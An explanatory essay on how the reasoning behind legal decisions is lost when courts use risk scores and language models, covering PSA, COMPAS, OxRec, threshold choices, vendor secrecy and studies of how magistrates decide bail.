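# How judges and parties lose the chain of reasoning when algorithms enter legal decisions

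## What lies between the input and the output?

Courts use algorithms at several stages of a case. When a judge decides whether to detain someone before trial or how long a sentence to impose, or when a parole board considers early release, the file may include a risk score. This is a number or label that estimates how likely the person is to miss court or to be arrested or convicted again. Some judges also use language models, AI systems that produce text in response to a written instruction (a prompt), to help draft judgments. Automated drafting is older than these models. *Through A Glass, Darkly* (Chesterman, 2020) describes a 2017 pilot in the Wujiang District of Suzhou, China, in which software generated proposed grounds of decision, including the sentence, at one click.

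These systems differ a great deal internally, but they look alike from the outside. Someone enters facts about a person or a case (the input), and the system returns a score, a label, a recommendation or a text (the output). The hidden steps are the parts of the process between input and output that the user cannot see or follow. *Research agenda for algorithmic fairness studies* (Kontiainen, Koulu and Sankari, 2022) similarly defines the "black box problem" as the difficulty of knowing causally how a system got from a given input to a certain output. A person who sees the input and the output but cannot say how one led to the other is in a state of cognitive disconnection. That person may be the judge, the defendant, the defendant's lawyer or a member of an appeal court.

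Not knowing how something works is often harmless. Chesterman gives the example of medicine, where regulators approve a treatment if robust trials show that it helps, even when nobody knows exactly how it works. He thinks courts are different because a judicial decision draws its authority partly from the public reasoning behind it.

### What reasons are for

The Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. R.E.M.* (2008) explains what that reasoning does. The appeal concerned whether a trial judge had given sufficient reasons for convicting a man of sexual offences against his stepdaughter. The people affected can learn from a judge's reasons why he or she decided as he or she did, and the public can use them to hold the court to account. A clear statement of the facts found and the law applied also helps an appeal court find errors and helps lawyers decide whether an appeal is worth bringing. The court's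 earlier decision on the duty to give reasons, *R. v. Sheppard* (2002), had already noted that reasons let the losing party know why he or she has lost.

The judges in *R.E.M.* mentioned two further benefits of written reasons. Writing them makes a judge more careful, since a strong impression of the facts sometimes does not hold up when the judge tries to put it on paper. Reasons also guide later courts. In common-law countries that guidance is binding, and Chesterman notes that the legal basis for the decision, the *ratio decidendi*, is what binds a lower court. A ruling with no discernible basis could therefore settle only the dispute before the court.

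An American bail case shows the trouble that missing reasons cause. In *United States v. Nwokoro*, decided in 2011, a trial judge had ordered Nwokoro, a tax preparer, held until trial as a flight risk, citing his money and ties in Nigeria. Federal law requires written reasons for such an order, but the judge had given none. His remarks at the hearing also did not mention the facts in Nwokoro's favor: he had never failed to appear in court, had no criminal record, no longer held a passport and had stayed in the area when he could have left. The appeal court could not tell why the judge had chosen detention, so it sent the case back for findings and reasons, without finding that detention was wrong.

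The duty to give reasons has limits, which affect what anyone can fairly ask of a machine. For a long time common-law courts recognised no general duty to give reasons, and juries still give none. Katz and Zamir (2025), in *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving*, call reason-giving a hallmark of judging but observe that many judicial decisions come without detailed reasons, or without any. In *R.E.M.* itself, the Supreme Court of Canada restored the convictions. It held that reasons must show why the judge reached the verdict, with a logical link between the verdict and its basis, but need not retrace how the judge reached it in a "watch me think" fashion.

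When the defendant Eric Loomis challenged the use of a risk score in Wisconsin, a lawyer for the state reasonably remarked that a judge's head is a black box too. Appeal courts have never required access to a judge's thoughts, only a stated basis for the decision that the losing party can attack and a higher court can test. A judge who relies on an algorithm's output still has to find such a basis.

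### One label, two routes

Take an invented score that a court might use at bail hearings. It has four items, and a clerk adds up the points.

| Fact about the person | Points | Person A | Person B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age under 23 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Pending charge | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Earlier missed hearing | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Earlier violent conviction | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 0–7 | 5 | 5 |

A total of 0 to 2 counts as low risk, 3 or 4 as moderate, and 5 to 7 as high. The system prints the recommendation "do not release" for anyone in the high band.

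Person A is 22, has a pending charge and once missed a hearing. Person B is 40 and has a pending charge, a missed hearing and an earlier conviction for violence. Both score 5. If the judge's sheet shows only the label and the recommendation, the two cases look identical.

A and B present quite different questions for the judge. Under the American federal test, as the Tenth Circuit appeals court describes it, a judge orders detention after finding that no condition or combination of conditions will reasonably assure the person's appearance and the safety of others. The concern with A is mostly about appearing in court, so a judge might ask why A missed the earlier hearing, or whether reminders and a weekly check-in would be enough. B's violent conviction raises the question of other people's safety, which reminders would not address. The judge would need different reasons for detaining A than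 for detaining B, and the word "high" does not provide those reasons.

The four items allow sixteen combinations, and five of them end in "high". One of the five describes a 22-year-old with a pending charge and a violent conviction who has never missed a hearing. On A's 23rd birthday, the total falls from 5 to 3 and the label changes to moderate, though A has done nothing differently. Anyone with the table could work this out in a minute, but it can't be worked out from the label alone. Even the table doesn't explain, for example, why youth should weigh as much as a violent conviction, who drew the line between 4 and 5, or why "high" should lead to "do not release" rather than "supervise closely".

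### Secret, incomprehensible or unfaithful

People lose the chain between input and output in three ways. The owner of the system may keep the steps secret, so that the court sees the label but not the table. The owner may disclose the steps to people who cannot understand them, as would happen if the table had four thousand interacting entries instead of four. Or someone may give a clear account of the steps that does not state what produced the result.

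That last possibility is easy to miss. Suppose A's sheet reads "high risk because of a pending charge and a missed hearing". Both facts are true, the judge can check them, and the sentence sounds sensible. But those two facts add up to only 3 points, which is a moderate score. A's age raised the score to high risk, and the sheet leaves it out. An explanation or a judge's statement of reasons is faithful if it identifies what actually produced the result, so the explanation on A's sheet is not faithful.

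The best-known classification of opacity comes from the sociologist Jenna Burrell, who in 2016 identified three sources, restated in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018): deliberate secrecy by companies or states; technical illiteracy, since reading code is a specialist skill; and a mismatch between mathematical optimisation in very many dimensions and human reasoning. Better training could help with illiteracy, but with mismatch, as *Data over dialogue* (2025) describes it, no explanation fits within the bounds of human understanding. *The Tyranny of Data?* (2016) recommends education and independent experts to address illiteracy, and simpler models to address mismatch, though these may be less accurate. It is less hopeful about secrecy, because companies and governments have clear interests in maintaining it.

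Chesterman similarly divides the legal problem into three kinds of opacity. Proprietary opacity protects an investment, and a judge can end it by ordering the owner to produce the information. Complex opacity arises where a system takes specialist skill to understand, often because many people have added to it over the years. Courts have long dealt with that by calling experts. Natural opacity is inherent in some machine-learning methods, and he sees no familiar remedy for it. Either someone devises new forms of explanation, or society accepts that some machine-made decisions have no explanation, or it keeps certain decisions away from machines.

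The match with Burrell is close but not exact. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) sensibly points out that opacity can come from a reader's illiteracy or a system's complexity, so a system may be understandable in principle and still opaque in practice to the people who have to use it.

Chesterman also distinguishes three kinds of harm from opacity, which the invented score can illustrate. Decisions may be inferior because nobody catches a mistake. If a clerk recorded A's missed hearing in error, only someone who knows that missed hearings count will think to check the record. Decisions may be impermissible because opacity hides a factor the judge has no right to use. Age, which gives A two points, is among the characteristics that discrimination laws commonly protect. Or decisions may be illegitimate simply because the court cannot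 state a basis for them. Better testing would help with inferior decisions, and audits would catch some impermissible ones, but neither would supply the missing reasons.

An unfaithful account fits awkwardly into both schemes, since people can see it and follow it. Research on explaining AI systems addresses it more directly. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) defines faithfulness as the extent to which an explanation accurately represents a model's behaviour for a particular input. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, because an explanation can persuade its readers and still miss the computations that influenced the output. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) warns that in legal settings such an explanation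 can give the appearance of principled reasoning while hiding biased or arbitrary patterns. Credit law already requires lenders who turn an applicant down to list their principal reasons, and according to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, the text and purposes of the rule require that list to reflect the real basis of the model's decision.

Judges can commit the same fault without a computer. In *R. v. Teskey*, a Canadian trial judge announced guilty verdicts and delivered his written reasons more than eleven months later. According to the commentary *Teskey* (2007), Justice Charron concluded that a reasonable person would doubt whether those reasons were the real basis for the convictions. The trial judge might have reviewed the evidence to defend, perhaps unknowingly, verdicts he had already announced. The Supreme Court of Canada (2007) set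 the convictions aside and ordered a new trial, with three of its nine judges dissenting.

Scholars disagree about which of these losses deserves the most attention. Cofone and Strandburg (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* that commentators often overstate technical opacity, since owners can disclose much about even the most inscrutable systems, including the characteristics of their training data, their main design parameters and how their errors are distributed across groups. They worry instead about deliberate secrecy, because owners can use trade secret claims to hide bias or careless work.

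Rost (2026) takes a similar view of sentencing in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*. Rost argues that COMPAS, a commercial risk score, is simple enough for any reviewer with statistical training to assess, and that only trade-secret protection prevents this. For the most capable AI models, Rost thinks full access to the internal numbers and training logs would not solve the problem. This account is a hypothesis based on one analyst's ratings of six arrangements for governing AI, but the part about sentencing scores seems right.

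Kontiainen and colleagues are more doubtful about what disclosure achieves. Published code may help an institution but do little for the individual, who would have to know what a correctly working system would have decided to show that this one made an error. Disclosure can therefore make the system clear to an expert without helping the defendant understand it.

### How three kinds of system produce an output

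A points-based score works by addition. Its designers take records of past defendants and typically use regression, a statistical method that finds the weights with which a set of facts best predicts an outcome such as a missed court date. They may then round the weights to whole numbers, and they choose the cut-offs. The invented score amounts to

total = 2 × (under 23) + 1 × (pending charge) + 2 × (missed hearing) + 2 × (violent conviction),

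where each bracket is worth 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. The Public Safety Assessment, an American pretrial score, is of this type. COMPAS is a near relative: Chesterman reports that its score for violent reoffending comes from an equation that weighs past violence and noncompliance against age, age at first arrest and education, much as a car insurer estimates the risk of an accident. Because the arithmetic is so easy, the loss that such scores invite is secrecy. An owner who withholds the weights withholds nearly everything, and publication lets anyone with a pencil redo the sum, though not judge whether the weights were well chosen.

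A machine-learned score starts from the same kind of records, but its designers leave the computer to find most of the rule. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) describes two phases, training and inference. During training, a program repeatedly predicts the outcomes of past cases, compares its predictions with what happened and adjusts its internal numbers to reduce the error. During inference, it applies those numbers to a new person. The trained program might be several hundred small decision trees, each adding a little to the total, or a neural network, in which layers of simple units pass values to one another. It may have no line that gives youth two points. Being 22 might raise A's score sharply in combination with the missed hearing, while B's score would hardly change if B were 22.

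The chain of reasoning is usually lost here because people cannot understand the calculation. An expert with every number could recompute A's score and still be unable to say in a sentence why it was high. *AI Literacy for Legal AI Systems* (2025) adds that even simple decision-tree models occasionally give inexplicable results. Courts may get more accurate predictions in exchange, as Chesterman cites studies in which machine learning outperformed older statistical methods. He also notes that, unlike with a human decision-maker, a tester with access to the model can change one input, such as A's age, and run it again to see whether the result changes. Because these models are hard to understand, developers often add a separate method to explain the output, but that explanation may be unfaithful to how the model produced it.

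A language model is also a neural network, but it is trained on text and produces text. Software splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the draft is complete. Because the pick usually involves some chance, the same prompt can produce a different draft on a second run. Given A's file and a request for a bail decision, the model will return a recommendation and paragraphs explaining it. It generates the explanation token by token, like the rest of the text, and the explanation is not a log of the computation. It may or may not match what drove the recommendation, and a judge cannot tell by reading it. The main concern is therefore unfaithfulness. Incomprehension is also a problem because the computation involves billions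 of internal numbers, and so is secrecy if the developer does not publish them.

Explanations drafted by a language model do look like legal reasons. *Judge AI* (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT a war-crimes appeal that Spamann and Klöhn had earlier put to judges and students, and compared their short explanations. GPT mentioned precedent 99% of the time, the judges 61% and the students 63%. There were only 31 judges, and the gap between them and GPT narrowed when the researchers rescaled the figures. Precedent did affect GPT's decisions in this experiment, so its citations may well have been accurate. But the researchers found that effect by comparing GPT's decisions across different versions of the case, and could not have found it from the explanations alone.

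## How do the steps get hidden inside organisations?

Most of the risk scores that courts use are simple enough to work out by hand. They become hard to follow because many people build and handle them, and each sees only part of the process. Designers choose what to predict and which facts to use. Local officials may decide what each score should lead to. An officer fills in the data, and software prints a page for the judge.

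Two American systems handle these stages very differently. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a pretrial score, comes from the philanthropy Arnold Ventures, which sets terms of use for every site that adopts it. COMPAS is a commercial product of Northpointe (now equivant), and agencies use it from bail to parole.

### What the score predicts

Nobody has a record of every crime, so designers predict events that police and courts do record. The PSA estimates the likelihood of a missed hearing, a new arrest and a new arrest for a violent offence. According to *How the PSA Works*, by Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, which supports courts using the score, a missed hearing counts only if the court responds with a warrant or something similar, so the measure depends partly on how a judge reacts. A new arrest counts even if police only issue a citation.

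Arrests are an imperfect measure of crime. Many offences never lead to an arrest, and police arrest some people who have done nothing wrong. Where police patrol heavily, the same behaviour produces more arrests, and a score built on arrest records will treat the difference as a difference in risk. Busuioc (2020), in *Accountable Artificial Intelligence*, describes how this error can reinforce itself when software directs patrols. A mistaken prediction of high crime brings more police to an area, and their arrests then seem to confirm the prediction.

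The PSA's designers at least publish their definitions. COMPAS scores "recidivism risk", a vaguer term. Northpointe's *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012) lists studies that tested these scores against any new arrest, felony arrests, arrests for offences against a person, noncompliance and return to prison. Some of the Michigan studies counted convictions instead. A judge who reads "high risk of recidivism" can't tell from the phrase which of these events to expect.

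### Which facts count, and for how much

The PSA uses nine factors, but each of its three estimates draws on a different selection.

| Factor | Missed hearing | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age at current arrest | No | Yes | Only if 20 or younger with a violent charge |
| Current violent offence | No | No | Yes |
| Pending charge | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Earlier misdemeanor conviction | Yes, as any conviction | Yes | Yes, as any conviction |
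| Earlier felony conviction | Yes, as any conviction | Yes | Yes, as any conviction |
| Earlier violent conviction | No | Yes | Yes |
| Missed hearing in the past two years | Yes | Yes | No |
| Older missed hearing | Yes | No | No |
| Earlier sentence to incarceration | No | Yes | No |

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) report in *Man and Machine* that the designers appear to have found the weights by logistic regression, a form of regression for yes-or-no outcomes. This gives an odds ratio for each factor, which is how many times higher the odds of the outcome are when the factor is present. The designers then rounded these ratios to whole numbers to make scoring easier. A ratio of 1.4 becomes one point and a ratio of 1.6 becomes two, so a small difference in the data can double a factor's weight.

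An officer adds up the points for each outcome. A conversion table turns the first two totals into scores from 1 to 6 and the third into a "violence flag", which is either present or absent. Utah State Courts' page *Public Safety Assessment* publishes the formula, a guide to applying it by hand and a spreadsheet that does the arithmetic.

Northpointe has published the form of its formula for violent reoffending but not the numbers in it:

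score = −w₁ × (age) − w₂ × (age at first arrest) + w₃ × (history of violence) + w₄ × (vocational and educational problems) + w₅ × (history of noncompliance)

The five weights are missing. The last three inputs are subscales, small scores that combine answers to a questionnaire. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, found that the company's documentation lists the questions behind each subscale but barely explains how the answers combine. They count 137 variables in the questionnaire, including one on how hard it is to find a job above minimum wage. Northpointe's guide lists only 28 items behind the violence score and 25 behind the general one, so most of the answers may not affect either score.

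Rudin and colleagues tried to reconstruct part of the model from public records in Broward County, Florida. They lacked many of the inputs, including every answer about work, education and drugs, so they looked for the lowest score at each age, which should belong to people with no criminal history before their current arrest. If the formula were linear in age, as the documentation indicated, these scores would lie on a straight line.

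The researchers estimate that each extra year of age lowers the general score by 0.056 up to about age 33, by 0.032 from then until about 50, and by 0.021 after that. Ten more years would therefore lower a 22-year-old's score by 0.56 but a 52-year-old's by only 0.21.

The best-known criticism of COMPAS came from the news organisation ProPublica, which concluded that the scores were biased against Black defendants even after allowing for age and criminal history. Its analysis assumed a straight-line relationship between age and score, and Rudin and colleagues think that assumption invalidates the conclusion. Their own reconstruction of COMPAS could also be wrong. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite earlier work that found COMPAS to be approximately linear, and Rudin and colleagues acknowledge that only the designers could verify their hypotheses. The company could settle much of this dispute by publishing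 the short formula behind the scores.

### Where "high" begins

In the invented bail score, 5 to 7 points counted as high risk. Suppose the court now starts the high band at 6. Persons A and B, with 5 points each, become moderate risks, and the sheet no longer prints "do not release" for either of them, although no fact about them has changed. The court might not notice that only people under 23 can now be high risk, because anyone aged 23 or over can score at most 5.

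Data can inform the choice of where to draw the line, but they can't settle it. Suppose 30 of every 100 people with 5 points would miss court or face a new arrest if released. With the line at 5, judges are advised against releasing any of the 100, including the 70 who would have caused no trouble. With the line at 6, judges no longer get that advice, and if they release all 100, 30 will miss court or be arrested again. The 30 is a measurement, but whether preventing those failures justifies holding 70 people needlessly depends on how bad one thinks each outcome is.

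A little algebra makes the value judgment explicit. Let D be the harm of detaining someone needlessly, F the harm of a failure after release, and p the probability of failure. If detention would prevent the failure, it does less harm than release when

p × F > (1 − p) × D, or equivalently p > D / (D + F).

Setting the line for "high" at 50% treats a failure and a needless detention as equally bad. Setting it at 20% treats a failure as four times as bad. Someone who sees only the word "high" cannot see that ratio, and the word looks like a finding about the person.

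Dutch probation services use several risk scores with different thresholds for "high" risk. *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026), a report by the justice inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid), gives the thresholds for two of them. On OxRec, "high" begins at a 50% chance of any reoffending but at a 30% chance of violent reoffending. On Static-99R, a score for men suspected or convicted of sexual offences, it begins at 19.6%. If courts detained people on the label alone, the 50% threshold would imply that releasing someone who reoffends is as bad as detaining someone needlessly. The 30% threshold would imply that it is 2.3 times as bad, and the 19.6% threshold about four times as bad. The labels only feed into advice, so the ratios may be unintended, and there may be good reasons to be more cautious about violence. But probation officers using Static-99R see the category without the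 percentage, and the inspectorate worries that they will misread it.

Resources can also influence where the cut-off for high risk is set. The US Justice Department's Bureau of Justice Assistance notes in *What Is Risk Assessment* that there is little empirical guidance on choosing cut-offs. It advises against labelling far more people high risk than the available resources can manage. That is sensible, but a person's label may then depend partly on a supervision budget.

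A COMPAS risk score also depends on a comparison group. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, ranks the group's scores and divides them into ten equal bands, or deciles. On the main risk scales, deciles 1 to 4 are low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. A person in decile 4 therefore looks riskier than 30% of the group and less risky than 60%. The agency that buys the system chooses the group from options such as male prisoners or women on probation. Northpointe warns in its guide that if the group is very violent, a low decile does not necessarily mean a low risk of violence.

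*Comparison of CORE Norm Groups*, a draft from Wisconsin's corrections department, shows how much the choice of comparison group can matter. The department had been comparing the people it assessed with a mixed group of 7,381 from six other states, drawn from prisons, jails, probation and parole. Compared with that group, people under community supervision in Wisconsin scored consistently lower and prisoners scored higher. The draft recommended using earlier Wisconsin cases for comparison instead. With the same answers and raw score, a probationer ranked against other Wisconsin probationers would tend to land in a higher decile than before.

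Deciles do carry information about rearrest. New York State's criminal justice agency, DCJS, found rearrest rates of 16.9% among people on probation whom COMPAS classed as low risk, 32.7% for medium and 53.8% for high. A judge with those figures would know that nearly half of the high-risk group had no new arrest, which the word "high" does not convey.

### How a score becomes advice

Each jurisdiction turns PSA scores into recommendations through its own Release Conditions Matrix, a grid that matches the scores for missed hearings and new arrests to a level of supervision. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* suggests that a team of judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers, police, jail staff and others decide what goes in each box and what colour it is.

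At first, the team has to do this without knowing how often local people with each score succeed on release. People with the lowest scores succeeded about 90% of the time in the places where researchers developed the PSA, but the rate could differ in another county. The guide recommends adjusting the grid once local results are available.

Some of the team's choices have little to do with the score. A person facing a first-degree violent charge with no criminal record will score very low, and the grid alone might place that person under almost no supervision. Many jurisdictions therefore tell judges to consider stricter conditions for certain charges, whatever the score. This may be reasonable, but it is a policy rather than a prediction. A framework for Davis County published by Utah State Courts obscures that distinction by crediting the PSA itself with recognising that some offences pose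 a higher risk and with providing a way to tighten conditions for them.

The PSA's supporters have tried to restrict these tables. In Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's slides, *Best Practices in Pretrial Moving to a Release Conditions Matrix* (2021), they told jurisdictions to leave out recommendations of detention, drop automatic increases based on the charge and avoid colours, especially orange and red. Under the current guide, the matrix becomes relevant only after a judge has decided to release someone, so it would not include the invented sheet's advice, "Do not release".

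These tables are often easy to find, and Utah's courts post theirs county by county. But a defendant who checks only the published PSA formula will not learn why a score of 4 brings weekly check-ins in one place and a monthly phone call in another. The local table sets those requirements, and the reasons for them may exist only in the memories of the people who attended the meeting.

### Who enters the data, and what reaches the judge

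Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Responsible Use of the Public Safety Assessment* (2022) requires staff to score only the assessment's nine factors, using set definitions. Staff take the answers from existing records. In California, San Luis Obispo County Probation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2021) lists CLETS, a statewide law-enforcement database, as the source for all cases and the CJIS database for local ones. If those records are wrong, the officer who fills in the form will probably copy the error without knowing it.

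COMPAS relies on a questionnaire, which gives people more chances to make mistakes. Rudin and colleagues found many people in Broward County with long criminal histories and low COMPAS scores. The researchers could not tell whether someone had mistyped an answer, the databases disagreed or the model gave those histories little weight. A company employee with the formula might have been able to tell, but a defendant could not.

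Software can introduce errors of its own. When Dutch probation services adopted OxRec in 2018, their system swapped the formulas for prisoners and people not in prison. It also used the wrong weight for drug problems, 0.512 instead of 0.571. The inspectorate found both faults in 2025, when staff were using the tool more than 43,500 times a year. It estimated that coding faults and unsuitable methods together put about 21% of cases in the wrong category for general reoffending, usually too low. That estimate comes from simulating every possible combination of answers, so the share of real people affected may have been different.

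The officers had little chance of noticing. Their screen did not show the weights, so they could not see which answers had raised a score. The software automatically copied the percentage and the category into the report, and some of those reports reached judges. The inspectorate found references to OxRec in 97 published court decisions.

In American courts, too, software prepares much of what the judge reads. The *PSA Scoring App* calculates the scores, applies the local matrix and produces a report. This prevents arithmetic mistakes, but it also puts a prediction and a local policy choice in one official-looking document. Northpointe's *COMPAS Risk Assessment*, a sample results page, shows the scores on scales from 1 to 10. The company's guide gives "Big bars, bad – little bars, good" as the simplest way to read such a chart. It describes this reading as simplistic but a good place to start,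 and a busy reader may go no further.

### Secrecy, contracts and divided work

Some of the hiding is deliberate. Northpointe keeps the weights in COMPAS, its risk assessment tool, as a trade secret, which Eric Loomis challenged in court. Rudin and colleagues acknowledge a fair argument for the secrecy, which is that COMPAS took years of research and a company may not invest in such work if competitors can copy it. They reject the argument for this use because academics have built simple models that predict reoffending just as well, at no cost to the courts. If they are right, the public gains little from the secrecy.

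Contracts extend vendors' secrecy to the government agencies that use their systems. The law professors Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman filed 42 open-records requests in 23 states about six predictive programs. According to the summary of their study in MIPLC's *Algorithmic Transparency for Governments*, most governments disclosed too little for anyone to evaluate accuracy and fairness. Some replied that their contracts barred them from releasing information, according to the Benton Institute's *When the Government Rules by Software, Citizens are Left in the Dark*. Goodman said one could see "who held the pen" when those contracts were written. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Transparency’s AI Problem* points out that public-records laws do not directly reach private vendors, so these laws offer only limited help.

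Even the PSA once came with a confidentiality clause. The Arnold Foundation (now Arnold Ventures) later stopped requiring it and offered to amend existing agreements. A representative of San Francisco's Superior Court said its contract still contained the clause, which nobody had removed even though the foundation no longer wanted secrecy.

Many agencies instead told Brauneis and Goodman that they had no relevant records. This may be a harder problem than trade secrecy, because an agency cannot disclose a record that does not exist, even under a court order. Such gaps are likely when the work is divided among people who each know only part of it. The statistician knows why a factor is worth two points but not what a county will do with the total. The county team knows why it chose weekly check-ins but may never have seen the original data. The officer knows the person and the answers, and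 the judge knows the case and the printed result. Each can honestly refer a question to somebody else. A judge who signs a draft that a law clerk prepared with a language model could be in much the same position.

When something goes wrong, one person may still get the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, Elish argues, the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and its makers, even if the operator had little control over the failure. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447.

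The argument fits the Dutch probation officers well. They had to run OxRec on everyone and give reasons if they disagreed with it, but could not see its formula, which was wrong. The argument fits judges less well, because they have the authority to disregard a score and often do. A judge who relies on a label without asking what it means bears some responsibility for that. Busuioc spreads responsibility more widely, to the companies that provide a system and the public bodies that buy and use it. She also argues that accountability requires information, an explanation and possible consequences. An officer who did not build the score can give very little of that explanation.

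### How much of this could courts undo?

The steps may be hidden mainly for institutional reasons. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that most risk scores in use around the world rely on older statistical formulas, not machine learning. They could identify only one advanced machine-learning system in use, at Pennsylvania's parole board, which used a random forest, a method that combines the results of many decision trees. Showing defendants how the other scores are calculated would require no scientific breakthrough. Rudin and colleagues go further and argue that some models that match more complicated ones in accuracy are simple enough for a judge to memorise.

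Disclosure can also take little effort. The Federal Bureau of Prisons' *Cut Points Used for PATTERN v. 1.3* lists every cut-off for a federal prison risk score on one page. Anyone can see from it that 54 points on the general scale makes a man medium risk and a woman high risk. The page does not justify the difference, but a prisoner's lawyer at least knows what to ask about.

OxRec shows that publishing a formula does not ensure that errors in its use are noticed. Its developers had published the full formula, but the swapped versions still went unnoticed for about seven years. Few readers of the formula would have expected the way the Dutch probation services handled ethnicity, either. To avoid using migration background directly, the services gave every person 30.75% of the weight for having one, because 30.75% of the Swedish prisoners in the original data were migrants. The inspectorate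 found the coding faults by examining the program code, its version history and the design documents. The probation services have since paused OxRec and plan to bring it back after repairs.

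## What does a ready-made answer do to a judge's reasoning?

How a risk score or a drafted text affects a judge's reasoning depends partly on how the judge reasoned before. Judges developed habits for getting through long lists of cases well before anyone gave them risk scores, and those habits can be as hard to see from the outside as a vendor's formula.

### Judging without a machine

English magistrates decide whether to release a defendant each time they adjourn a case. Most are lay people, and they work quickly. Dhami's *Bailing and jailing the fast and frugal way* (2001), a doctoral thesis in psychology, describes one session in which the average bail hearing took a little over three minutes, counting from the defendant's entrance.

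Dhami sent magistrates 41 invented cases to find out how they reach these decisions. The cases varied nine facts, including the offence, the defendant's record, ties to the community and what the prosecutor wanted. Eighty-one magistrates from 44 courts completed the set. Dhami then looked for the rule that best reproduced each magistrate's decisions.

The rule that did best on average is a short checklist. A person following it ranks the facts and checks them in order, up to a set maximum. As soon as one counts against the defendant, say because the offence is serious, the person imposes conditions or custody and ignores everything else. If none does, the person releases the defendant without conditions. The best version of the checklist had only one fact for 75.3% of the magistrates and two for another 21%.

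Those percentages compare only longer and shorter versions of the same checklist, so they are easy to over-read. Dhami also tried a weighted sum of all nine facts, the kind of formula used in a points-based risk score. It matched 73.6% of the decisions used to build it, and the checklist matched 74.0%. On seven further cases per person, held back for testing, the checklist matched 65.6% and the weighted sum 59.3%. The checklist alone performed best for only about a third of the magistrates. *On the complexity of traffic judges' decisions* compared similar rules in a different kind of court and did not reproduce the checklist's advantage, although the checklist came close to the weighted method while using only a fraction of the facts. Magistrates may well base their decisions on very few facts, but a fuller weighing of the facts would produce much the same pattern.

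The magistrates' own accounts are more troubling, because they often seem not to match their decisions. Dhami asked each magistrate to rank the nine facts by importance. Of the 61 whose decisions best matched a one-fact checklist, only 13 ranked that fact first. As a group, the magistrates ranked the facts named in bail law higher than their decisions suggested, and ranked others, such as the defendant's gender, lower. They were still confident, averaging 8.3 out of 10, but the more confident ones treated repeated cases no more consistently than the rest. Some of the mismatch may come from the method, since a magistrate's ranking could be right and the fitted checklist wrong.

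Published opinions show a similar gap between the factors judges list and those that decide the case. American courts work through a long list of factors to decide whether shoppers would confuse two trademarks. The law professor Barton Beebe examined 331 federal opinions from 2000 to 2004 and found that a few factors decided most cases, and that judges tended to make their findings on the other factors fit the result.

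### Twenty-one magistrates in Texas

Invented cases leave out a lot, so evidence from real hearings is useful. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses 22,361 cases that 21 magistrates decided in Harris County, Texas, between 2020 and 2025. At each hearing, the magistrate chose between a personal bond, a promise to return that costs nothing up front, and a bond the defendant had to secure with money. The magistrates granted personal bonds in 17.5% of the cases.

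The researchers tried to reproduce each magistrate's choices with a decision tree, a short chain of yes-or-no questions about matters such as age, earlier warrants and pending charges. Many different trees can fit the same decisions about equally well, so they first listed all the good small trees for each magistrate. They then set aside the cases that none of those trees predicted correctly (about 18% of the total) and fitted a new tree to the rest. For 17 of the 21 magistrates, the new tree matched at least 85% of the remaining decisions.

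Removing the cases that no tree can predict inevitably raises the trees' measured accuracy. Before the removal, the best tree matched at least 85% of rulings for only four magistrates. For the magistrate labelled Judge 4, the match rose from 66% to about 92%. The researchers also switched to a different method of building trees, which may account for part of the rise. Because magistrates refused so many personal bonds, a tree that always predicted refusal would have matched 82.5% of all the rulings, although Judge 4's tree predicted both grants and refusals well.

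The removed cases are arguably the most interesting ones, though Manchanda and colleagues defend removing them as a way to clear out noise. Harris County magistrates write a few lines on a form about their reasons and the evidence they relied on. The researchers read the forms for 100 of the removed cases and could account for every one. Some forms contained mistakes, such as ticks in two mutually exclusive boxes. In other cases the magistrate knew about charges in another county, or heard details that the database has no field for. For example, two family assaults had the same legal classification, but one was far more brutal, and only the defendant in the less brutal case got a personal bond.

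A magistrate released a defendant who said he had missed court because he was in custody elsewhere. The invented bail score adds two points for a missed hearing, whatever the reason. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe this as a general difference between judges and scores. A judge can consider facts that no one recorded, such as signs of remorse, but can also be influenced by noise, including the defendant's manner and the judge's own tiredness.

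Bail decisions in Harris County appear to contain a lot of noise. In pairs of similar cases, the same magistrate reached the same result 76% of the time, while two different magistrates agreed only about 55% of the time, not much better than a coin toss. The pairs were similar only in their recorded facts, so unrecorded details must explain some of the disagreement. Still, the factors that mattered also varied between magistrates. The defendant's age was important in the models of all 21 magistrates, but whether the defendant was African American was among the top 15 factors for 12 of them. The models cannot show that race caused any of those decisions.

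A decision tree can reproduce a magistrate's decisions without reflecting how the magistrate thought, just as an explanation of a risk score can match the score without describing how it was calculated. These trees do show that many bail decisions are more routine than the language of individual justice implies.

### Hunches and the reasons that follow them

The American legal realists, a loose school of judges and scholars in the 1920s and 1930s, would have expected this. They argued that judges commonly reach a result by intuition and find the legal grounds afterwards. In 1929 the federal judge Joseph Hutcheson said openly that he waited for a hunch and then wrote an opinion to justify it.

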